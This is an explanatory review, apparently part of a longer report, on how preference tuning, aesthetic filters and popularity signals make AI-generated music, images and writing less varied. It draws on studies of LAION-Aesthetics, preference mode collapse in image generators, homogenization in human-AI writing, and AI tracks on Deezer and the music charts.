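Preference tuning is poorly suited to adding styles that a model lacks. It multiplies the share of each kind of output by some factor, so a style that the model can't produce stays at zero however much people would like it. Raters can't reward music in a maqam, for example, if the model never produces any. The songs in SongEval are in English and Chinese, and "world music" is one of the nine genres from which ChatGPT built its requests.

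Adding training music might help more than balancing it between languages. When Chen and colleagues doubled their training data from 60,000 to 120,000 hours, the share of Chinese songs in the lowest score band fell from 33% to 2%. Giving English songs twice as many hours as Chinese ones, with the same total, raised that share only to 4%. The comparison covers two languages, both with plenty of recorded music, so it is weak evidence about a tradition with a few hundred hours.

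### What commercial services do with likes

Google is the clearest documented case of a company that tuned a music generator on its users' choices. Cideron and colleagues hoped to keep releasing tuned models, collecting new choices from users and tuning again. They also mentioned the possibility of models for individual users. The paper doesn't say that Google turned these research plans into a product.

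Much less is clear about Suno and Udio, whose songs researchers have studied from the outside. Yao and colleagues, for example, paid for access to the two services and to Mureka and collected the finished recordings. Such work can't show whether a company trains on likes, plays or a user's past requests, or whether a record label that licensed its catalogue would hand over play counts too. A service with many users has the data to repeat Google's experiment, and the method is public. That makes it reasonable to suspect that companies use it, but doesn't show that they do.

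In a set of comparisons that Kim and colleagues used for training, crowdworkers chose clips from two versions of Suno 67% to 69% of the time, and real recordings, mostly by amateurs, 59% of the time. A scoring model trained on those choices gives high scores to music that sounds like Suno's, and tuning another generator with it will push that generator toward the same sound. The language model Olmo 3 picked up habits from other companies' chat models in a similar way, through the answers it learned to imitate.

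None of these music studies compares a generator trained on recordings that all count equally with the same generator trained on the same recordings with popular ones counting for more. The piano experiment and MusicRL come closest, because both compare a model before and after tuning, but the piano experiment used a program's predictions of enjoyment and MusicRL didn't measure variety. The freely licensed recordings that Kim and colleagues scored come with listening counts, so a researcher could train both versions and give them the same requests many times. If the version that favored popular recordings produced less varied music, popularity would be the cause. If both were equally narrow, the cause would have to be the collection or the way the model learns.

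## Image generators tuned on popular taste

Developers can bring popular taste into an image generator by training it on pictures that people are likely to enjoy, and later by tuning it on people's choices between generated pictures. Commercial music services keep both steps private, but one widely used picture filter is public, along with the ratings used to build it, so researchers can check which pictures it keeps.

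### Filtering pictures by predicted liking

The filter comes from LAION, a non-profit that publishes huge lists of web pictures and their captions. LAION's founder, Schuhmann, explains in *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022) that the organisation trained a small program to predict how much people would like a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. The program then scored 2.37 billion pictures with English captions. About 600 million scored at least 5, 12 million at least 6, and 625,000 at least 6.5.

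The makers of Stable Diffusion V1, an early public image generator, first trained it on all 2.3 billion pictures, according to Andy Baio's blog Waxy. They then trained it further on the 600 million that the program expected people to like, which gave those pictures extra weight.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where the ratings came from.

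| Pictures | Number | Who rated them | Average ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in online photography contests, 2002–2012 | 255,530 | Members of the contest site | 210 |
| Pictures made by an early AI generator | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| Logos from the web | 26,730 | 18 LAION volunteers | 1.5 |

The 50 most active enthusiasts gave 87% of the ratings in the second collection. Schuhmann's taste also counted, because he kept the version of the program whose top pictures looked best to him, although others predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. The program therefore mostly predicts what hobby photographers and AI enthusiasts like, much as the programs that judge generated music learned from small panels of musicians.

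LAION's program learned only the average of each photograph's contest ratings, so it treated a photograph that half the voters scored 2 and half scored 8 the same as one that everybody scored 5. The researchers who first collected the ratings found that the photographs that divided voters most were often unconventional.

### What scores highly

Taylor and colleagues ran the program on about 81,000 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopaedia of mostly Western art. Realistic cityscapes, portraits and landscapes scored highest.

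| WikiArt works | Number | Median score | Scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edouard Cortès, French cityscapes | 214 | 7.09 | 208 |
| Antoine Blanchard, French cityscapes | 170 | 6.94 | 168 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 1 |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 5.22 | 0 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 0 |
| All abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |

They also scored 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the departments of African, Egyptian, Islamic, or Greek and Roman art. The program also gave low scores to photographs of objects, so culture is probably not the whole reason. Only one of 37,709 pictures of European sculpture and decorative art reached 6.5.

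Researchers often use the 6.5 cutoff to pick pictures for further training, but Stable Diffusion's makers used 5, which lets many more pictures through. At that cutoff, most of the Picassos, Warhols and Dalís would have passed, but more than half of the abstract paintings would have failed, as would at least half of the pictures in 15 of the museum's 19 departments.

In LAION's own collection, pictures scoring 6.5 or more had captions mentioning women more often than chance would predict, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people less often. 80 Level's *Exploring the Images Used to Train Stable Diffusion's AI* describes a search of the 12 million pictures that scored at least 6. Almost half came from 100 websites, and the artist named most often was Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages. The search covered only pictures that had passed the filter, so Kinkade may have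 come first because he is popular on the web rather than because the filter favored his work.

These audits show which pictures a developer would keep or drop, but not how much the filter changed the images Stable Diffusion generates, because nobody has trained the same model with and without it.

### Choosing between generated pictures

Preference tuning of image generators draws on a few large collections of human choices. For Pick-a-Pic, one of these collections, people saw two generated pictures and clicked the one they personally preferred. About 5,000 people made more than a million choices, according to *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026). The second version of the Human Preference Dataset has 798,000 choices from only 57 people, about 14,000 each. They ranked pictures by a mixture of personal appeal, image quality and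 how well the picture matched the request.

Developers trained a reward model on that second collection and called its output the Human Preference Score. The model turns the request and the picture into two lists of numbers and scores the picture by how similar the lists are. Training adjusted the model so that pictures people chose score higher than pictures they rejected.

A newer version, HPSv3, depends even more on consensus. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that HPSv3's raters first had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time. Its developers then trained it only on pairs where confidence that the raters agreed was above 95%. This filtered out the kind of disagreement that LAION's program had averaged.

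### Preference mode collapse

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when developers optimize for such a score. They tuned FLUX.1 Dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, with two existing methods. Its Human Preference Score rose from 0.310 to 0.361 with DanceGRPO and to 0.367 with Flow-GRPO.

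The pictures became glossy and alike. When the researchers asked for portraits of people of different ages and ethnicities, the tuned models drew nearly the same face each time. Requests for dim lighting or black and white produced the models' usual look instead. Chen and colleagues call this preference mode collapse, in which a model produces a narrow range of pictures that the reward model scores highly. The tuned models' score also fell from 0.66 to 0.52 on a separate test of whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number and colours.

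The researchers built a test called DivGenBench to measure the narrowing. It has 3,200 requests, 800 for each of four kinds of variety. Every request specifies a feature, such as arched eyebrows, Cubism, three boats or muted colours.

For faces, a face-recognition program compares every pair of portraits, and a lower average similarity means more varied people. For style, another program matches each generated picture to the most similar painting in a large reference set and estimates what share of the set the pictures would eventually match. The score is that share divided by the share real paintings match. For layout, the model draws the same request several times, and software measures how far the objects move between pictures. The tone score adds up the pictures' variation in saturation, brightness and contrast.

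| | Human Preference Score | Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest preference score and lost the most variety on all four measures. Its range of styles fell by three-quarters and its range of tone by more than half.

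DivGenBench mostly tests whether a model draws different things when people ask for different things. Apart from layout, these measures therefore differ from the tests of lost variety in chat models, where researchers gave one request many times and compared the answers. A developer could defend a chat model that always writes about rivers by saying that nobody asked for anything else, but that defence doesn't work for an image model that draws its usual style when asked for Cubism.

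Twenty people then compared pictures from five models and picked the model that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose the untuned FLUX 26.7% of the time, the version tuned with DanceGRPO 10.3% and the version tuned with Flow-GRPO 7.7%. So people could also see the narrowing that the software had measured.

Part of the damage came from tuning on a single score. When the researchers also rewarded pictures for matching the request, as measured by an older program called CLIP, Flow-GRPO's style score rose from 0.044 to 0.133 and its tone score from 0.168 to 0.316. Both were still below the untuned model's scores.

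### How the correction works

Chen and colleagues noticed that the reward model gave a high score to a shiny, over-rendered picture even when the request was for minimalism. When they added the word "realistic" to the request before scoring, the score fell, bringing it closer to a person's judgment. They decided to look for a general adjustment of this kind instead of choosing words by hand.

The reward model represents each request as a list of numbers, $e$. The correction is another list, $b$, which the researchers add to $e$ and subtract from it:

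$$e_+ = e + b, \qquad e_- = e - b.$$

They then score pictures against

$$\tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-),$$

with $\omega$ set at 1.5. Apart from some rescaling, this equals $e + 2b$, so the correction moves every request the same distance in the same direction.

To find $b$, Chen and colleagues keep the generator fixed and adjust $b$ for 3,000 steps to maximise the reward model's scores for the generator's pictures. They then fix $b$ and tune the generator for 20 steps on the corrected score. This probably works because the correction raises the scores of pictures FLUX already draws, so tuning gains less by making them glossier. If so, it resembles the KL penalty, which also keeps a model near its starting point. Chen and colleagues see a difference, because a penalty only limits how strongly training changes the model, while their correction alters the direction of the change.

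The results in the table may partly reflect lighter training, since the researchers trained the two collapsing models for 300 steps. SRPO, the third existing method, also used only 20 steps and kept most of FLUX's variety. In a fairer test, the researchers added the same correction to DanceGRPO and left its other settings alone. The style score rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and the tone score from 0.259 to 0.437, both above the untuned model's. But the Human Preference Score reached only 0.319, barely higher than before tuning. The correction preserved variety but removed most of the rise in preference score that tuning was meant to produce.

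### A flaw in the score or in the taste

Chen and colleagues blame biases in the reward model, which they think scores some pictures higher than people would. Their correction can't show whether they are right, because it learns from the reward model's scores and the generator's pictures, with no new human judgements. It therefore can't distinguish a mistake in the reward model from a real popular liking for glossy pictures.

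Their other study with human judges gives some independent support. Twenty people compared pictures from the five models for 100 requests and chose the corrected model's picture as the best overall 48% of the time. This suggests people don't want as much gloss as the score rewards. But the researchers had told them to consider detail, natural colours and the match with the request, and such instructions can change what people choose.

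Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, found a bias that starts with people, who tend to rank a picture higher when they find the face in it more attractive. They asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces and told them that all were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Participants then rated how attractive each face was. The bias appeared even between two real photographs. It appeared whether the instructions asked about image quality or aesthetic preference, but it was stronger for preference.

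In a simulated contest based on the same rankings, attractive AI faces led less attractive real ones by about 124 points on the rating scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of the time. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the pictures, so some may have called a face attractive because they had just placed it first.

A second experiment avoids that problem. Mannering and colleagues used software to strengthen or weaken 40 features, one at a time, in 100 photographs of faces, then scored the results with reward models. Attractiveness, as the labels in the photo collection defined it, was the feature most strongly correlated with the score in four of the five reward models trained on human choices. The correlation was 0.68 for the version of the Human Preference Score that Chen and colleagues used and 0.64 for the model trained on Pick-a-Pic. The exception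 was ImageReward, at 0.30. Its raters were told to judge accuracy, fidelity and harmlessness, not personal appeal.

So the reward models learned at least one bias from people. Tuning can then exaggerate it through majority amplification, even if the reward model matches the raters' preferences perfectly. Mannering and colleagues found that tuned generators drew younger and more feminine faces, and sometimes drew an attractive face when asked for an unattractive one.

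Some developers want this bias. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent image generator tuned with a separate reward for portraits, which scores facial attractiveness along with realistic skin and hair. Most people who ask for a portrait may well be pleased with the result, but it is less useful to someone who wants an ordinary face for a story about ordinary people.

Guo and colleagues tested requests that a score based on popular taste is bound to handle badly. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for features that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. In one example, HPSv3, a program built to score generated pictures, gave 11.56 to a conventional picture that ignored the rewritten request and 0.17 to one that followed it. They also report that Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while typical polished AI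 pictures score between 10 and 15. This is weak evidence, because it is a single painting and HPSv3 was not built to score paintings, but it is consistent with the program's low scores for deliberately ugly pictures.

### Tuning to one person's taste

Maerten and colleagues tried to predict what individuals like. They generated 5,077 pictures with two recent models, Flux 2 and Nano Banana, and collected about 70,000 ratings from 15 people per picture. They then trained a program to predict each person's rating from the picture, the prompt and information about the rater, such as age and experience of art. For a new person, the program uses 15 of their ratings to find the five people in its training data with the most similar taste, then combines the information it has stored about them.

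The improvement over a pooled score was small. For new people, the program picked the preferred picture of a pair 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. On pairs where people disagreed about which picture was better, it was right 61% of the time for people already in its data and 55% for new ones. Guessing would be right half the time. Taste in pictures is hard to predict from a few ratings, and some of it may be too unstable to predict.

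The researchers next used the program to steer a generator without changing the generator. A language model wrote 20 versions of a request, the generator drew each one, and the program picked the picture it predicted a particular person would like most. The request for that picture became the starting point for the next round, up to a total of five rounds. The researchers repeated the process with HPSv3 and with Q-Align, another pooled score, in place of the program. Viewers then compared the results without knowing how each was made. The last column of the table converts the researchers' scores into expected wins.

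| Picture | Score | Expected wins against the untouched picture |
|---|---|---|
| Steered to the viewer's own taste | 1065 | 57% |
| Steered to another person's taste | 1038 | 53% |
| Untouched | 1016 | |
| Steered by HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Steered by Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

People preferred unsteered pictures to those steered by the pooled scores. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that strong optimisation responds to flaws in the reward model as well as to real tastes. Personal steering did better, but nearly half of its advantage remained when the program used somebody else's taste, so much of the benefit did not depend on the individual.

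Maerten and colleagues also found that steering towards younger people's taste produced more saturated colours. Guo and colleagues report that 89% of HPSv3's raters were between 18 and 40. So the bright, saturated look that people associate with AI pictures may partly reflect one age group's taste, which developers then treat as everybody's.

Steering an image generator by each viewer's taste could make pictures more varied across a population but less varied for each person. When the researchers steered the same request twice for one viewer, starting from a picture of plants against raw concrete, both runs ended with a weathered concrete wall and a mystical forest. They took this as a sign that the program had found a stable preference, but it also means that the viewer would keep getting the same forest. The study measured how much people liked the pictures but not how varied they were.

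A less demanding approach gives each person their own mixture of existing scores. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) learns the mixture from a few choices between pictures and predicted about 90% of the choices of simulated users. Those users' tastes were mixtures of the same scores, which makes their choices easier to predict than real people's. The method also can't represent a taste that none of the existing scores measures.

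### Sameness without popularity

Pictures can become alike even when nobody rates them. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a description, LLaVA described that picture in up to 50 words, and Stable Diffusion XL drew a new picture from LLaVA's description. The loop ran for 100 rounds.

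The researchers chose 100 opening descriptions that were as different from each other as possible. They ran each one at seven temperature settings, which control how random LLaVA's word choices are, for 700 runs in total. One run began with a description of a prime minister studying strategy documents for a fragile peace deal. The pictures later showed people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room.

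The 700 runs ended in 12 groups of similar scenes, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music" because the scenes are pleasant, generic and commercially safe. Higher temperatures made the pictures change more from round to round but still led to much the same scenes. Sixteen other combinations of image generators and image-describing models, with 40 runs each, also ended in clusters of similar pictures.

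The figure of 12 is approximate. The researchers used a statistical rule of thumb to choose the number of groups for the final descriptions, and the same rule gave between 14 and 20 groups when they analysed each temperature separately. Some groups are also broad, such as the one for domestic scenes and food. The evidence for convergence is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of scenes.

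The loop uses no popularity signal. The models don't learn during a run, and neither people nor reward models choose between the pictures. Each round loses whatever the description leaves out, and the generator fills the gap with something common in its training data. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze says the common denominator in that data is "what we take pictures of". Frequency in the training data can therefore have some of the effect that preference has elsewhere. A subject that people often photograph will recur in the loop even if viewers are tired of it.

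Popular taste may still have affected the models earlier. One generator in the additional combinations, Stable Diffusion v1.5, belongs to the family trained on LAION's filtered pictures. The instructions to LLaVA may have mattered too, because the researchers asked for descriptions "in vivid, artistic terms", which could turn a plain room into a palace. In the additional combinations, the choice of describing model explained about 14% of the variation in how much descriptions changed from round to round, while the choice of image generator explained almost none.

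People do something similar when they pass on stories or drawings from memory. Hintze and colleagues cite the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which stories drifted towards what each person in the chain already expected. They also cite research suggesting that people who communicate through drawings keep more variety when they can respond to each other. The loop had no such feedback, so nobody could point out that the prime minister had disappeared.

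## Writers who use AI and listeners who stream it

Hintze and colleagues' picture loop had no people in it. A writer who uses AI can reject its suggestions, and a listener can skip its songs, so culture narrows only if the works people make or spend time on grow more alike. To detect this, researchers need works by many people and something to compare them with, such as older works or works made without AI help. To trace the change to popularity, they also need to compare a tuned model with an untuned one, and few studies do all of this.

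### Better stories that were more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone, another could click a button for a three-sentence story idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third could ask for up to five ideas. Participants could not copy and paste the ideas. Nearly nine in ten of those who had the button used it.

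Another 600 people then rated the stories from 1 to 9 on several scales, without knowing which writers had received help. The ratings for "usefulness" covered whether a story suited its readers and could become a published book. The researchers also scored each story from 0 to 100 on how close its meaning was to the average of the other stories in its group.

| Change compared with writing alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
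|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The 0.87-point rise in similarity is larger than it looks, because it is about 11% of the 8.1-point range of the unaided stories' scores. Stories by people who could use the button were also about four points closer in meaning to GPT-4's ideas than unaided stories were. They probably resembled each other because their writers had started from similar ideas.

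Before writing, each person listed ten words as different from one another as possible, a common test of creativity. People with low scores gained most from the AI ideas. When they could use five, readers rated their stories up to 26.6% better written and up to 22.6% more enjoyable, which put them level with the high scorers. The high scorers gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser say the AI "professionalizes" the stories, which recalls Frith's account of pop as professional craft. The writers themselves didn't notice the improvement. Those with AI ideas rated their own stories about the same as those without them did.

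Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person does what is best for them and everybody ends up worse off. If readers rate AI-aided stories more highly, every writer has a reason to use AI, but the more writers use it, the more alike stories become.

The dilemma would last only if readers kept rewarding AI-aided stories after they became common. The experiment doesn't test this, because each reader saw only six stories, two on each subject, and had little chance to tire of a pattern. Askin and Mauskapf found that hits did slightly better when they differed a little from others on the chart. If readers behave the same way, writers would eventually have some reason to avoid the usual AI plot. Weaker writers might still gain more from AI's polish than they lost by sounding like everyone else.

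All the ideas came from one tuned model answering the same fixed request, so the experiment also can't show whether preference tuning contributed.

### A tuned model and an untuned one as writing aids

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, come closest to isolating the effect of tuning. They hired 38 experienced writers, all native English speakers, through the freelance site Upwork. The writers produced 300 short essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with OpenAI's base model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. When writers pressed Tab, the model suggested five continuations, which they could accept, edit or reject.

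People used the two models in much the same way, asking for suggestions about nine times per essay and accepting around 70% of them. The researchers recorded every keystroke, so they knew which words came from the model.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text from the model | none | 36% | 32% |
| Similarity of main points (0–1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
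| Distinct main points, as a share of all | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Five-word phrases that repeated another | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

Essays people wrote with InstructGPT were more alike than those people wrote with GPT-3 or alone, and the difference was statistically significant. Essays written with GPT-3 were about as varied as those written alone. The researchers set both models to choose words fairly randomly, so low randomness can't explain the difference.

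The narrowing came mainly from the sentences that InstructGPT contributed, while the sentences people typed themselves stayed as varied as before. This suggests that the model put similar material into many people's work and didn't make the writers themselves less imaginative, at least within an essay. If so, the loss of variety should grow with the share of text people accept from the model, and a writer who lets it draft the whole essay would add little variety.

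The differences are modest, the writers were doing a paid task, and both models are old. InstructGPT had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as training on people's preferences, and Karouzos and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning removed most of the variety in Olmo 3. InstructGPT may also have come from a newer base model than the GPT-3 in the experiment. So the result is good evidence that tuning as a whole made a writing aid more uniform, but weaker evidence that people's preferences were the reason.

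### Larger losses in other kinds of work

Other experiments have also found that AI improves individual work but makes the work less varied overall. Wan and Kalman (2025) summarise several of them in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI at work, describes another, on inventing toys.

| Task | How people used AI | Change in variety |
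|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | AI drafted the text | 60% more similar |
| Advertisements | AI reviewed people's text | 32% more similar |
| Summaries of scientific abstracts | AI assisted the writer | Uniformity score rose from 27.1% to 45.6% |
| Ideas for toys | People used ChatGPT | Unique ideas fell from 100% to 6% |

The researchers used different measures, so the rows don't show which task suffered most. The toy figure is the most extreme result in a study that also covered gift ideas and new uses for household objects. The figure depends on how alike two ideas must be before they stop counting as unique, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed how misleading such a cutoff can be for metaphors. Still, a different cutoff seems unlikely to make a gap that large disappear.

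The toy ideas also led two teams to different verdicts. Lee and Chung, who ran the original experiment, reported that people with ChatGPT had more creative ideas. Meincke and colleagues reanalysed those ideas as a collection and found much less variety. A company that wants one good toy would care about the first result, but a toy shop needs variety to fill its shelves.

Some of the extra similarity is harmless, as it was when tuned models made fewer mistakes in maths. The AI-assisted summaries kept 40% of the original abstracts' keywords, compared with 31% for summaries people wrote alone. Two accurate summaries of the same abstract should be similar. Advertisements are different because advertisers usually want to stand out from competitors.

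Wan and Kalman also cite a study of consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, whose tasks were closer to ordinary professional work than the online volunteers' writing about jungles. Consultants who used AI produced more solutions to client problems, and judges rated those solutions higher, but they were less varied.

The largest estimates of lost variety compare people with models working alone. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that Moon, Green and Kushlev found in three studies that an essay by a person added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as an essay by GPT-4. This comparison applies if people have GPT-4 write their essays for them. It overstates the loss when people do most of the writing and take a few suggestions, as the writers Padmakumar and He studied did.

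None of these comparisons includes an untuned model, so they measure the effect of using AI, whatever made the AI uniform.

### Indian writers and Western style

A model can also make groups of people more alike, even if people within each group stay as varied as before. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes an experiment in which 118 Indian and American participants wrote about their cultural practices and values, some of them randomly assigned to get AI suggestions as they typed. The suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western patterns. Americans also gained more productivity from the suggestions, and Indians had to put in more effort for a similar benefit.

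The researchers decided at random who got AI suggestions, so Indian writers with and without AI presumably had the same readers in mind. A wish for Western readers therefore can't explain this shift toward a Western style, although writers outside the West do sometimes choose one for that reason, much as the small countries in Frith's account hoped for an international hit.

The experiment doesn't show why the suggestions leaned toward Western writing. The model may have learned mostly from Western text, its raters may have preferred Western prose, or both. Separate reward models for each country, like those Oh and colleagues trained, would help with the raters' preferences but could do little about a shortage of Indian writing in the initial training data. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing* calls the pattern "AI colonialism" and warns that the resulting prose could become training data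 for later models. The study covers only two countries and one kind of task, and it doesn't show whether Indian writers keep the Western habits once the suggestions stop.

### When AI help kept or raised variety

Wan and Kalman thought that Doshi and Hauser's stories converged because every writer had received ideas generated by the same prompt. When they ran that prompt 30 times, the plots averaged 91 out of 100 for similarity. They then had ChatGPT invent ten fictional writers with different backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking, such as Carlos from the Caribbean, who likes comedy and technology. A newer model, GPT-4o, wrote 30 plots in the style of each.

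Plots written in the manner of one persona had an average similarity score of 87, compared with 83 for plots from different personas. All the scores are high partly because the plots share a genre and a length. When people wrote stories using the varied plots, their stories were as varied as those of people who wrote without AI. When each writer was given one plot, the stories may have been slightly more varied.

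The personas may explain only part of the added variety in the plots. The researchers asked for each persona's 31 plots in a single request, so the model had its earlier plots as context and could avoid repeating them. Doshi and Hauser requested each plot separately, so the model had no access to the others. Either way, the result is encouraging for companies that make writing software, because they could vary the instructions behind the scenes without retraining the model. People who type a plain request into an ordinary chat model don't get those varied instructions.

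*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) describes a large experiment in which participants thought of unusual uses for an everyday object after seeing examples, some from AI and some from people. The AI examples made participants' ideas more varied, though on average no more creative.

This result may differ from Doshi and Hauser's because the examples mixed AI ideas with human ones. In a mixture, AI ideas give people one more place to start, whereas people who see only AI ideas start from the same place. The task also differs, because naming a use for an object takes a few words and leaves little room for the plots a model tends to produce.

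How people divide the work with AI probably matters too. In the advertising experiment, similarity rose almost twice as much when AI drafted as when it reviewed. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* argues that a well-designed division of work could keep the gains in speed and quality without the loss of variety. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most experiments keep a person in charge and let AI assist, while in some newer arrangements AI runs most of the process and a person steps in at one stage. It therefore tests how variety depends on when a person contributes, and whether their influence survives the AI's later steps.

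### AI songs as a share of uploads and of streams

Writing experiments measure what people make but not what reaches an audience, which can be very different. Music streaming gives better information about audiences. The French streaming service Deezer uses a program to detect songs made entirely with generators such as Suno and Udio. In July 2026, Belfiore reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that these songs made up more than half of daily uploads for the first time.

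Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to the company's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). It tagged 13.4 million such tracks in 2025, or about 37,000 a day, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian news report *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, so the daily supply has more than doubled. Yet AI songs account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning fake plays set up to collect royalties. If 85% are still fraudulent, real listening to fully AI-generated songs makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

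Uploads and streams can give opposite answers about whether AI is making music more alike. Suppose people make ten styles of music in equal amounts, and AI adds an eleventh. If AI songs are half of all uploads but 3% of streams, the effective number of styles falls from 10 to about 6.3 among uploads, while among streams it rises slightly, to about 10.7.

AI makes releasing an extra flop even cheaper than it was for the record companies Frith described, and a fraudster doesn't need any record to succeed with the public. The large number of uploads is therefore weak evidence of what listeners like. Fake plays are a problem for popularity-weighted training, because a developer who weighted songs by raw play counts would treat a bot's plays as listeners' preferences.

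The small share of streams also reflects Deezer's policy. By August 2026 it had kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, and it plans a switch that removes them from search results too. Since July it has deleted AI tracks that nobody has played for six months. AI songs may have a larger audience on services that recommend them freely.

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), a later company announcement, gives some evidence for this. It reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. One track in a library of hundreds is not much, and people who change services may be unusually curious about music. But many of them probably didn't know it was there. In an Ipsos survey of eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists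 contained no such music. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% would be mistaken about their own playlists.

In the previous year's survey, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. If they had to label each song separately, random guessing would have got all three right about one time in eight, so people may tend to assume that a song is human. The new survey found that 54% expect AI to bring more low-quality, generic-sounding music to streaming services. This finding reflects people's fears, and neither survey compared the songs.

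### AI songs on the charts

AI acts first appeared on charts where a song needs very few sales to place. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on *Billboard*'s chart of country song downloads. Backstage Country's *AI-Created Act Breaking Rust Claims Top Spot on Billboard Country Chart* (2025) gives an estimate of about 3,000 sales. VICE describes a song by another AI act that charted with only 1,000 downloads that week. Semancik (2025) observes in *Your new favorite band may be AI* that topping such a chart is less remarkable than reaching the Hot 100.

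According to TechRound, AI-assisted acts supplied a third of the top ten on the country downloads chart dated 15 November, including Breaking Rust at number one and Cain Walker at number three. Both acts are linked to the same songwriter, Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor, but a count of new artists like Peterson and Berger's would count them as two separate artists.

Xania Monet, an AI singer created by the writer Telisha Jones, has a larger audience. Relix's *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart* says Monet has appeared on *Billboard*'s gospel and R&B charts, and TechRound reports 44.4 million total American streams.

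The first AI-generated song on the Hot 100 itself was "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, according to Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated* (2026). It reached number 58 in the summer of 2026. The producer Medasin showed that a generator called Treblo could easily reproduce its singing style. Stereogum then ran the song through Treblo's own detector, which rated it very likely to have been made with Treblo. Fenix Flexin had denied the claim for months. Catlin (2026), in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer*, reports that he then acknowledged using AI but said it had nothing to do with the recording process.

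Stereogum calls "Rubberz" a synthpop pastiche with an imitation of Morrissey, the singer of the 1980s band the Smiths. A song can copy the past closely and still sound unlike the other songs on the current chart, and Askin and Mauskapf's typicality score would measure only its similarity to those songs. Medasin showed that Treblo reused several lyrical motifs from "Rubberz" in other songs. A single song like this adds variety to the chart, but a dozen by different singers might sound like the work of one act.

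The biggest success so far is "The Adult I Dreamed Of", a Korean song by a project called MEOMURU. The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026) reports that the song came out in June and spread as background music for short videos. On 13 November 2026 it became the first AI-generated song to top the Top 100 on Melon, Korea's largest music streaming service, and it stayed at number one for more than a week. Two producers planned, wrote and edited the song, and used Suno for the voice. The lyrics, about how adult life differs from what children expect, appealed especially to people in their thirties and forties.

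The Korea Times attributes part of the song's appeal to the feel of a rock ballad, the form that Frith traced to Elton John and Bernie Taupin. The AI produced a kind of song that had been popular for about fifty years, which fits Frith's idea of musical conservatism well. But two experienced professionals chose the form, and they might have chosen it for a human singer too, so we can't tell from the song's popularity whether Suno made their music more conventional.

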